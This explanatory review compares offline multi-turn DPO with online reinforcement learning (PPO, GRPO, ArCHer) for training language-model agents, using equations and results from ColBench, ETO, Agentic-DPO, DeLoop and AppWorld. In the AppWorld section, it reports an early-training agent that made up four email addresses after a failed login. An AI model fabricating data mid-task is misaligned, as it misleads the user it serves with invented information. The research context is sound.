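# Offline multi-turn DPO and online multi-turn reinforcement learning: what the direct comparisons show

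## How models are trained on whole conversations, offline and online

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. They then adjust it to make its output useful, a stage called post-training. Early post-training work dealt mostly with single answers to single prompts. But assistants and agents hold conversations or work through tasks in steps, and what they write early on affects what they read later.

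Multi-turn training is post-training on whole conversations. In offline training, developers collect the conversations beforehand, sort them into better and worse, and train the model on that fixed set. The usual method is multi-turn direct preference optimization (multi-turn DPO). In online training, the model holds new conversations while it learns, and each one receives a score. The usual methods, PPO and GRPO, are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of examples to copy. Researchers disagree about which approach works better, partly because the terms "offline" and "online" are so broad.

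### An assistant that has to ask first

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ColBench, in which a user wants a Python function of up to 50 lines but gives the assistant only a short description and the function's signature. The assistant has at most ten rounds to ask about the missing conditions and edge cases.

In one test task, the function must determine whether a government should recognize a tribe. The reference solution returns True for any tribe that is already recognized. For other tribes, it requires an ancestry ratio of at least 0.25 and three specific documents. Before any training on the task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, asked about the ratio and the documents and got clear answers to both questions. But it never asked about tribes that are already recognized, and its code returns False for them.

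The basic vocabulary fits this example. A turn is one complete message or action by the model, followed by a reply from the user or the environment (a code interpreter, say, or a database). A trajectory is the full record of one conversation or one attempt at a task:

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T)$$

Here $x$ is the user's opening request, $a_t$ is the assistant's message at turn $t$, and $o_t$ is the reply to it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible next message given the history so far. Its parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training changes. Since the model writes in tokens, the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

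The reward is the number that scores a trajectory. In the programming half of ColBench, it is 1 if the final function passes all ten hidden unit tests and 0 otherwise. It is given only at the end, so it doesn't show which of the model's questions helped.

Human users are slow and expensive, so a second language model, called the user simulator, usually takes their place. Real users may behave differently from the simulator, a problem known as simulator shift. In ColBench, the simulator is a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which sees the reference code and answers each question briefly in plain language, without writing code itself. Zhou and colleagues found that the untrained 8B model solved 6.9% of the tasks when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could ask the simulator questions first.

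*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates static settings from interactive ones. In a static setting the history is the same whatever the model writes, while in an interactive one the next input depends on the model's last message, which in one of the survey's examples is a clarifying question. Stored conversations are static. If the model learns halfway through training to ask about tribes that already have recognition, and no stored conversation contains that question, the data won't contain a user's answer to it.

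### Learning from a stored pair

For offline training on ColBench, Zhou and colleagues generated 15,000 conversations, with the 8B model as assistant and the 70B model as user. Two attempts at the same task with different scores form a preference pair, where $\tau^w$ denotes the higher-scoring attempt (the winner) and $\tau^l$ the lower-scoring one (the loser).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loss that learns from such pairs, and applied it to single answers. The paper starts from the familiar objective of maximising reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the starting point of training. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then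 rescales the results so that they sum to one.

They solved that formula for the reward. The reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. If the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, then developers can train the policy directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model.

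For conversations, the log-ratio of one answer becomes a sum over all the assistant's messages, with $h_t$ for the history before turn $t$:

$$S(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,S(\tau^w) - S(\tau^l)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The user's words do not appear in these sums. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show why by writing out the probability of the whole trajectory. The factors for the outside replies are the same under the policy and the reference policy, so they drop out of the ratio. (Their printed equations put the loser before the winner, which taken literally would train the model towards its failures. The order above is that of Rafailov and colleagues.)

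In code, a mask achieves the same result. It is a list of ones and zeros that switches the loss on or off at each token. A practical guide to post-training, *What Broke & Why* (2026), assigns a one to the model's own reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and a zero to tool results and retrieved passages. Masked tokens stay in the context because later turns depend on them, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) notes for an agent that queries databases. Without the mask, that agent would learn to predict the rows that the database returns. Online methods need the mask too, and *MTSQL-R1* (2025) applies it to query results and human instructions in GRPO training. *FinTrace* (2026) applies it to tool responses in DPO training on financial tasks.

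Suppose that after some training the log-ratio sum is +2.0 for the successful conversation and −1.0 for the failed one. The assistant's side of the successful conversation is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference policy ($e^{2}$), and its side of the failed one is about 0.37 times as probable ($e^{-1}$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhou and colleagues used, the margin is 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.55.

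At the start of training both sums are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A gap of 3 between the sums already reflects a large change in probability, but it lowers the loss by only a fifth. Lowering the loss to 0.05 would take a gap of about 30. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy drift far from the reference policy.

Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the winner's tokens and lowers that of the loser's, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The sigmoid factor is 0.43 for the pair above. It would be 0.57 if the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, so wrong rankings get more weight. Every message in a conversation gets the same weight, so a pointless question in a successful conversation becomes more probable along with the good ones.

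Xiong and colleagues prove that, for conversations, the loss leads to the best policy only if the history fully determines each outside reply. A Python interpreter more or less meets that condition, since the same code gives the same output. A person, or a language model playing one, does not, because the same question may draw a helpful answer one day and a vague one the next. The formula then has a leftover term that does not cancel between the winning and losing conversations. This term is the difference between how promising the conversation looks after the reply it got and how promising it would look after an average reply.

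The size of the leftover term depends on how much the user's replies vary. With probability of at least 0.9, it is no more than four times the square root of the variances summed over the turns, so it is small when the user answers in much the same way each time. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the term with a learned value network, which they say blurs the line between preference learning and classical reinforcement learning, but they left that version to future work. Zhou and colleagues trained their multi-turn DPO on conversations with a simulated user, where the simple loss is in principle biased.

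### Learning from fresh attempts

Policy-gradient methods start from conversations that the policy has just held. Training is on-policy when the conversations come from the current policy, or from a copy only slightly older. *C3* (2026) writes the general update for multi-turn agents as

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \hat{A}_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid s_i)\Big]$$

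where $z_i$ is a token the model wrote, $s_i$ is everything before it, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than a baseline expectation. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline at all, failed conversations would contribute nothing to the update. A baseline gives them a negative weight, and a good one also reduces the noise in the estimate.

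Conversations take time to generate, so developers like to take several update steps on each batch. After the first step the batch is already slightly out of date. PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, limits the damage. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

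If $\epsilon = 0.2$, the advantage is +0.8, and a token has become 1.5 times as probable as when the model wrote it, the unclipped term is 1.2 and the clipped term is 0.96. The objective uses the minimum, 0.96, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With the same ratio but an advantage of −0.4, the terms are −0.6 and −0.48. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the update can still correct the increase by lowering the token's probability.

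PPO also needs a source of advantages. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual source as a learned value function, or critic, which predicts future reward from any point in the conversation. Training a critic takes additional computing resources. According to Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, PPO training on human feedback can involve four separate language models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

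A cheaper baseline comes from repeated attempts at the same task. The leave-one-out method, which *Back to Basics* (2024) used to train language models on human preferences, compares each attempt with the average of the others:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} R_i$$

Chen and colleagues combined this baseline with the PPO clip to train an agent that operates simulated consumer apps, with six attempts per task. Suppose the model also makes six attempts at the tribe function, and two pass all the tests while four fail. Each successful attempt has one success among the other five, so its baseline is 0.2 and its advantage is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. Each failed attempt has two successes among the other five, so its baseline is 0.4 and its advantage is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The six advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 0.8 = 4 × 0.4.

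GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also does without a critic. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, a formula that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out in full:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

In the example, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.41 and each failure about −0.71. These are the leave-one-out values multiplied by a factor that varies from task to task. The factor is 1.67 when three of six attempts succeed and 2.24 when only one does. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, therefore gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all the attempts ended the same way.

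Chen and colleagues got better results without the division. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also left it out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* but still call their method GRPO, so two results reported under that name may come from different formulas.

If all six attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. DPO can't use the task either, because there is no successful attempt to prefer in a pair.

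### Three choices under one label

A comparison of offline DPO with online reinforcement learning usually changes three things at once, although each can vary independently: the source of the trajectories, the loss used to update the model, and whether credit is assigned to a whole trajectory, a turn or a token.

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss fixed and varied how often they refreshed the model that generates the training answers. Training is offline if that model is never refreshed and semi-online if it is refreshed every 5, 10 or 100 updates. Refreshing it after every update gives online DPO, which applies the same loss to pairs the current policy has just produced. Online and semi-online DPO performed about as well as online GRPO, and all three clearly beat offline DPO. In these experiments, fresh data mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. The tasks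 were mathematics problems and ordinary user requests, all single-turn, with no follow-up messages from users.

Even the multi-turn DPO loss doesn't require stored data. Xiong and colleagues trained in rounds and collected new pairs with the current policy in each round. *FinTrace* falls between using stored data and collecting new data, since each pair has a reference trajectory as the winner and the model's own attempt as the loser.

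From the same attempts, the DPO loss uses only which of two trajectories is better. The six attempts above could supply up to eight pairs, each matching a success with a failure, and Lanchantin and colleagues draw one success and one failure at random. A policy gradient uses all six attempts at once and depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. The methods are still similar enough that *DeepSeekMath* places DPO, PPO and GRPO in one common scheme, together with rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised training on only the successful trajectories.

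The choices constrain each other somewhat. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO can learn from answers that another model wrote, whereas GRPO requires samples from the current policy. This helps explain why "offline" and "DPO" so often appear together.

Credit assignment is the choice that most often goes unmentioned. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) divides it into deciding how much of the final outcome each action deserves and deciding how to spread that amount over the action's tokens. Standard GRPO skips both steps and gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. In the tribe example, a wasted question therefore gets an advantage of about +1.41 if the attempt succeeds. *CAPO* (2026) lists several attempts to assign credit more finely, including GiGPO and Turn-PPO. A hierarchical critic goes further by estimating value at two levels. In *VETTA* (2026), one output of the critic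 evaluates complete responses, another evaluates tokens within a response, and a PPO update combines the two.

The usual labels convey little about SWEET-RL, Zhou and colleagues' own method, because it combines offline conversations with on-policy messages. It first trains a critic on stored conversations and lets that critic see the reference code. Then, at each turn of a stored conversation, the current policy writes 16 candidate messages and the critic ranks them. The DPO loss trains the policy on a pair of these messages, one from the upper half of the ranking and one from the lower, so credit goes to single turns. No user, real or simulated, has to answer any of the 16 messages.

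| Method | Where the trajectories come from | Loss | What receives credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn DPO (offline) | A fixed set from before training | DPO loss on pairs | The whole trajectory |
| Online DPO | Pairs that the current policy produces during training | DPO loss on pairs | The whole trajectory |
| PPO | The current policy or a slightly older copy | Clipped policy gradient | Usually each token, through a critic |
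| GRPO | The current policy or a slightly older copy | Clipped policy gradient, with the group average as baseline | The whole trajectory; every token gets the same advantage |
| Hierarchical critic (as in *VETTA*) | The current policy or a slightly older copy | Clipped policy gradient | Turns, and tokens within each turn |

Chen and colleagues note that ArCHer, an earlier hierarchical critic, mixes older stored data with fresh data, so it does not fit the last row.

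Supporters of offline preference training think stored pairs of better and worse conversations can teach a model most of what it needs, with fewer resources and less instability than live interaction. Supporters of online reinforcement learning think a model must train on the replies its own messages provoke, preferably with credit assigned to each turn, before it can learn strategies that the stored conversations lack. Others still train on comparisons of better and worse conversations but use ones the model has recently produced, as the REFUEL algorithm does, because they think fresh data provide most of the benefit.

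## The case for offline preference training

One argument for training on stored preference pairs is that live conversations are expensive and can't be rewound to find out how a real user would have answered a different question. The other two are that past failures are worth learning from and that training is more stable without a critic or a live environment. The experiments support the claim about failures most strongly and the claim about stability least.

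### The price of a live conversation

Zhou and colleagues excluded PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, from their ColBench study. Both methods need fresh conversations, and Zhou and colleagues argue that conversations with people cost too much to collect. The study therefore compares offline methods only with one another and does not show whether PPO would have beaten them.

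The users in ColBench are language models, though, and running it requires little more than access to those models and a few Python packages, so an online run was possible. The cost argument applies to the deployments Zhou and colleagues had in mind, where the users are human.

The case for offline training is much stronger there, particularly against GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Six attempts at the tribe function would require someone to have the same conversation six times without remembering the earlier ones.

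Simulated users make online training less expensive, but each step still takes much longer than an offline step. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) trained a 9B model on τ-bench retail, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated shop customer. A step of its offline method took 1.6 times as long as a step of ordinary supervised training. A step of GRPO, an online method, took 13.6 times as long because every step needs new multi-turn conversations. Total training time also depends on how many steps each method needs.

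Stored conversations can also be reused. Zhou and colleagues trained the 8B model with multi-turn DPO on four passes through 15,000 programming conversations, then used the same conversations again for a 70B model. PPO can use each batch for only a few updates.

### What failures add to successes

Rejection fine-tuning trains only on successful trajectories, so it is a good control for DPO. If DPO on pairs does better with similar data, the failed trajectories in those pairs probably helped.

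Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this on agents in *Trial and Error*, which introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate expert trajectories, then had the resulting agent attempt every training task once. When its score differed from the expert's, they paired the two trajectories, with the higher-scoring one as the winner, and trained the agent on the pairs with the DPO loss. The improved agent could then attempt the tasks again and produce new failures to train on.

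The experiments used three text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory for elementary experiments, and ALFWorld consists of household chores. The first two give partial credit, while ALFWorld gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new variations |
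|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Rejection fine-tuning added the agent's own successes to the expert data, while ETO trained the agent on comparisons between its failures and the expert data. ETO scored higher in every column of the results table. Its largest lead, 10.7 points, was on new variations of ScienceWorld tasks, where an agent that has learned to boil water might have to boil lead.

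ETO is semi-online in the terms used here, although Song and colleagues call it an iterative offline framework. Each round collects new losing trajectories from the model being trained and pairs them with expert trajectories from a fixed set.

On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the agent improved for two rounds and began to decline after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent performed worse than one trained only to imitate experts. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round used the same fixed set of tasks and expert solutions.

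Learning from failures also helped only once the model could already do the task. In a separate WebShop test without expert data, the untrained Llama model scored 17.9. Training it on pairs of its own good and bad attempts lowered the score to 12.5, while rejection fine-tuning raised it to 48.4. Training on pairs after rejection fine-tuning raised the score further, to 51.2.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced DMPO, which changes the loss. In the ordinary multi-turn loss, a longer trajectory contributes more terms to the margin regardless of its quality. The effect could be considerable, since expert trajectories in the ETO data averaged 4.9 turns on WebShop and 14.4 on ScienceWorld. Chen and Yuille describe DMPO as normalising for length. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues later compared DMPO with online methods on AppWorld,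 a benchmark of simulated consumer apps.

ColBench tests the value of failures more cleanly, because all the methods started from the same stored conversations. In its second half, the assistant reproduces a web page it cannot see. The assistant submits about 100 lines of HTML, and a simulated user who can see both pages describes the differences. Zhou and colleagues stored 6,000 such conversations. They used a model that compares images to measure how close the final page came to the target, and counted a win when it was closer than GPT-4o's page.

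| Training method | 8B, programming tasks solved | 8B, web pages won against GPT-4o | 70B, programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2% | 38.6% | 31.9% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% | 45.6% |

On the programming tasks, multi-turn DPO gained 12.0 points over the untrained 8B model, about twice the gain from rejection fine-tuning. With 1,000 test tasks, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the 6.2-point gap between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks. The web-page test has only 500 tasks, so the 4.2-point gap there is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report that rejection fine-tuning often led the model to memorise solutions to the training tasks, and that the rejected conversations in DPO reduced this problem.

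The strongest result for stored data is in the 70B column. Zhou and colleagues trained the 70B model on conversations that the 8B model had produced. Rejection fine-tuning made it worse, probably because it trained the model to copy a weaker model's messages word for word. Multi-turn DPO improved it by 6.8 points using the same conversations. DPO only raises the probability of the better conversation relative to the worse one, so neither needs to be as good as what the 70B model would have written.

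### When a critic helps

SWEET-RL beat multi-turn DPO by 6.0 points on programming tasks with an 8B model. Its critic assigns credit to single turns, but it did better than plain DPO only when it had access to the answer, so turn-level credit alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

The critic scores a message by how much more probable it has become, averaged over the message's tokens:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{l=1}^{L_t} \log\frac{\pi_\psi(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}$$

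Here $\pi_\psi$ is the critic, itself a language model, $L_t$ is the number of tokens in the message, and $c$ is the reference solution, which the assistant never sees. To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues sum these scores over the winning conversation and over the losing one, then put the two sums into the DPO loss. The critic is a close relative of the multi-turn DPO model because it learns from the same kind of pairs with the same kind of loss, but its scores are averaged over the tokens in each message and it sees the reference solution. It can work out that a question about already recognized tribes is worth asking, for example, because the solution's code contains a branch for them.

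When Zhou and colleagues hid the reference solution from the critic, success fell from 40.4% to 31.2%, which is 3.2 points below plain multi-turn DPO but above rejection fine-tuning. With a more conventional critic, which has an extra output layer that predicts a single number, success was 36.2% even though the critic had access to the solution. Without the averaging over tokens, the assistant learned to write shorter and shorter messages until it solved only 3.6% of the tasks.

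This matters to the case for offline training because many logs lack a reference solution. A company may know which support conversations ended well but have no record of the ideal answer. For such logs, the ColBench results favour plain multi-turn DPO over a learned critic. They also mean that part of SWEET-RL's lead comes from information that was not available to the DPO baseline.

Plain DPO was also ahead of SWEET-RL when the dataset was small, at 3,000 training samples. SWEET-RL needs enough data to train a reliable critic before the assistant can benefit, and it overtook DPO as the data grew. SWEET-RL's lead was also smaller on the 70B model, at 3.8 points, though both methods were learning from another model's conversations in that case.

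### Simpler, but not always more stable

Offline DPO has fewer parts than online RL because it needs no critic, reward model or live environment, but it is less clear whether this makes it more dependable.

The PPO results in the ETO table are early evidence for offline training. Starting from the same imitation-trained agent as ETO, PPO improved the WebShop score slightly but lowered the score on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 60.0 to 22.1. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, made worse by ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward.

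The PPO run that finished 38 points below its starting point shows that this particular setup failed, but it is poor evidence of what PPO can achieve. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports a PPO baseline with a critic that completed 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The baseline scored 73.8 on WebShop. The two studies differ in too many ways for these numbers to rank PPO against ETO, but an all-or-nothing reward evidently does not always lead to the collapse that Song and colleagues recorded.

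Offline preference training can collapse as well. Song and colleagues tried a version of ETO that compared single actions instead of whole trajectories, and at the usual learning rate its WebShop score fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a larger $\beta$ raised the score to 62.8, just below plain imitation. They suspect that the final reward was too crude a measure of a single action's quality.

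ETO gave erratic results when Chen and Yuille applied it to a newer 9B model. On τ-bench retail, it averaged 20.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, while imitation alone reached 21.7%. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that multi-turn DPO and SWEET-RL gave consistent results across learning rates and values of $\beta$. Offline training avoids failures caused by a live environment or a badly trained critic, but optimizing its loss can still produce a useless policy.

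### Offline pairs against GRPO

Two papers from 2026 compare methods based on stored trajectories with an online GRPO baseline. Agentic-DPO, published in July, starts from expert trajectories and looks for mistakes the model would make. At each expert decision, the current model proposes four possible next actions. The method discards any that it cannot parse or that are equivalent to the expert's action. It then builds a preference pair with the expert's action as the preferred one and the most probable remaining action as the rejected one.

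Suppose the expert looks up a customer by name and postcode, while the model's most probable alternative is to ask the customer for an order number. The loss compares these two actions after the same history. Nobody carries out the model's losing action, so the method needs no customer, real or simulated. Chen and Yuille let the model propose new mistakes in each of five rounds, so the losing action in every pair is recent even though the histories are fixed.

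They add two safeguards. They continue training the model to imitate the expert, with a weight of 0.5 on this term in the total loss. They also present the same decision in several formats, for example by changing the tool name `find_user_id_by_name_zip` to `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`, because a model trained on only one format may learn to prefer the style of the winning action instead of the decision behind it.

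The table shows averages over three training runs with models from the Qwen3.5 family. StableToolBench tests whether a model calls the right tool.

| Training method | StableToolBench, 2B | StableToolBench, 9B | τ-bench retail, 2B | τ-bench retail, 4B | τ-bench retail, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.1% | 78.5% | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| Imitation with varied formats | 83.4% | 92.2% | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
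| ETO | 85.3% | 92.5% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 88.6% | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 94.1% | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

On τ-bench with the 9B model, Agentic-DPO and GRPO are effectively tied. Their averages differ by 1.4 points, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.5. With the smaller models, Agentic-DPO leads by 3.1 points, which is only suggestive with three runs per method. Even a tie supports offline training, because each GRPO step took much longer.

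Much of Agentic-DPO's lead on StableToolBench came from varied formats rather than preferences. Varied formats alone raised the 2B model from 57.1% to 83.4%, which accounts for 26.3 of the 33.8 points that Agentic-DPO gained over plain imitation. GRPO's small groups also put it at a disadvantage there. It used groups of four attempts, and often all four were right or all four were wrong, so the computed advantages were zero. Larger groups would have produced fewer ties. On τ-bench, varied formats added only 2.1 points to the 9B model, and the comparison with the model's own mistakes added another 17.6.

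Agentic-DPO also depends heavily on imitation. Without an initial round of imitation training, the 2B model scored zero on StableToolBench because it stopped producing tool calls that the software could read. When Chen and Yuille kept that initial round but dropped imitation from the later training, the model scored 72.5%, lower than with varied-format imitation alone. Their formula for the first update gives the imitation term a weight of 0.5 and the preference term a weight of at most 0.004. The imitation gradient shrinks as the model matches the expert more closely, so the preference term may matter more than those weights suggest. Even so, the results support combining imitation with preference learning more than they support DPO alone.

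Another limit is that every pair begins at a point an expert reached, so the model gets no practice in situations that only its own mistakes would create. Chen and Yuille recommend the method when expert trajectories cover the important decisions, and they accept that tasks needing wider exploration may still benefit from live interaction.

The second comparison, from *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), concerns a narrower fault. Agents on long tasks often repeat a tool call and get exactly the same result. On CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks for tool-using agents, an 8B model before DeLoop training did this at least once in 57.3% of tasks when it had to work from summaries of its earlier steps. DeLoop builds preference pairs without any scoring, using the repeated call as the rejected action and the first later action that breaks the loop as the preferred one.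 The 8,000 pairs come from attempts the model made before training, and 82.6% of the pairs come from failed attempts.

After DPO training on these pairs, the model looped in 6.1% of tasks. Supervised training on the winning actions alone left the rate at 37.7%, which is further evidence that the losing actions matter. An online GRPO version, which penalised every repeated call during live attempts, looped in 15.0% of tasks.

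The reduction in loops came with little change in the number of tasks solved. The 8B model solved 25.1% before training, 25.9% after DPO and 24.7% after GRPO. On a test set of 300 tasks, the difference between the two methods is about four tasks, and the GRPO figure comes from a single run. Part of the reduction in loops came from the model giving up sooner. At points where the untrained model had been about to repeat itself, the share of cases in which the model submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% before DPO to 24.0% after it.

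Chen and colleagues did not run GRPO with task success as the reward, which is the usual setup. They reasoned that one reward per attempt would be too sparse, since even rewarding each step for matching a known correct action produced different scores within only 2.7% of groups. But that share rose to 20.5% when they gave partial credit and sampled more varied actions, so it depended partly on their settings. *DeLoop* therefore shows that DPO was better than GRPO at removing one unwanted behavior, but not which method would solve more tasks.

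Larger models did solve more tasks after DeLoop training. A 14B model went from solving 45.1% of tasks to 52.3% after training on 2,331 preference pairs from its own attempts. When trained on 8,000 pairs from the 8B model, it looped even less but solved only 44.3%. In ColBench, a 70B model gained from a smaller model's conversations, so stored data can transfer between models, but the 14B model solved more tasks only when trained on its own attempts.

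## The case for online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning lets the model practice recovering from its own mistakes, which Agentic-DPO does not. The model can also discover behavior that no stored conversation contains, and its reward depends on how its own attempts turn out. An offline DPO loss depends only on how well the model separates preferred from rejected examples in the stored data, so it can keep falling while the model's own conversations get no better.

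The experiments are fairly good evidence for training on fresh attempts. They are weaker evidence on how reinforcement learning compares with DPO, because the leading DPO method in the main comparison also trained on fresh attempts.

### Mistakes that the logs leave out

In one AppWorld task, an agent must like all of today's Venmo payments that involve the user's roommates. Chen and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld with a method called LOOP, and they reproduce an attempt at this task from early in training. The agent looked for the roommates in the phone app without logging in, got an error, gave up on the app and made up four email addresses. Late in training, the agent logged in to the phone app and found the roommates among the contacts before liking any payments.

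A log of correct solutions would not contain that error or the recovery from it. On tasks held back from training, the untrained model gave up on 23% of its failed calls to apps, while the trained model gave up on 7.6%. Some other changes are less consistent. After training, the agent used words such as "assume" in its reasoning about 30 times less often on the held-back tasks, but only about 20% less often on the training tasks.

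Chen and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate the working programs that AppWorld supplies for each training task. Success on the normal test fell from 39.2% to 6.2%. Every step in those programs succeeds, so the agent gets no practice with errors. Some of the programs also rely on facts that an agent would have to look up, such as the contents of a text message, so the drop makes stored data look weaker than it is.

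A fairer test trains the model on its own successes. For rejection fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each task repeatedly, for up to eight hours at each of 20 randomness settings. This produced 1,613 successful attempts covering 87 of the 90 training tasks, and training on them raised success on the normal test to 47.9%. Expert iteration also imitates successes and ignores failures, but it keeps collecting small new batches from the best model so far, and it reached 58.3%.

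The 10.4-point gap between the two methods is the study's closest measure of what fresh data adds. Rejection fine-tuning probably didn't lag because of a shortage of successes, since the original model could already solve nearly every training task at least once. However, the two methods also differed in how much data they used and how many rounds of training they ran. A second large round of rejection fine-tuning brought no significant improvement, so collecting new data once more was not enough.

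After online training, the agent could also do the same task in many different ways. Chen and colleagues had the trained agent attempt the roommate task 100 times. It succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those successes each used a unique sequence of calls. The researchers think this variety explains why the agent did not overfit to a training set of only 72 tasks.

### A critic for whole messages

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reuses the conversations that PPO discards, to make online training less wasteful. Methods that reuse old data often rely on a token-level critic, which has to carry a final reward back through hundreds of tokens. ArCHer instead combines a critic that scores whole messages with a policy that learns token by token within each message.

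In Twenty Questions, one of the test tasks, the agent tries to guess a hidden household item from a list of 157 by asking up to 20 yes/no questions. It loses 1 point for each question except a correct guess, which ends the game. Scores therefore range from −20 to 0.

In each round of training, the current policy first plays some games. Every turn goes into a replay buffer, which still holds turns from earlier versions of the policy. The critic then learns from the buffer. It has two parts, and training moves each one towards a target:

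$$Q(s,a) \;\to\; r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[Q(s,a)]$$

$Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward if the agent sends message $a$ after history $s$. $V(s)$ predicts it before the agent chooses a message. The reward for the turn is $r$, the history after the user's reply is $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. The critic uses temporal-difference learning, which updates each prediction from the next one instead of waiting for the end of the game.

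Suppose the agent asks whether the object is man-made, and the critic estimates the value of the history after the answer as −6. Without discounting, the target for that question is −1 − 6 = −7. If the policy's typical question at that point is worth −8, this question has an advantage of +1.

ArCHer computes the target for $V$ using messages sampled from the current policy, which keeps the critic up to date even though many of the games in the buffer are old. The targets come from slowly changing copies of the critic. ArCHer also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics of this kind tend to overestimate.

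In the last step, the policy generates a new message for a history from the buffer, and the critic estimates the message's advantage, $A = Q - V$. REINFORCE then updates the policy, using the same advantage for every token in the message.

As in the later SWEET-RL, the critic estimates where the new message would lead, so nobody has to answer it. For long messages, ArCHer can add a second baseline that predicts the advantage from the tokens written so far. This baseline improved results considerably in a game where the agent wrote longer and more varied questions.

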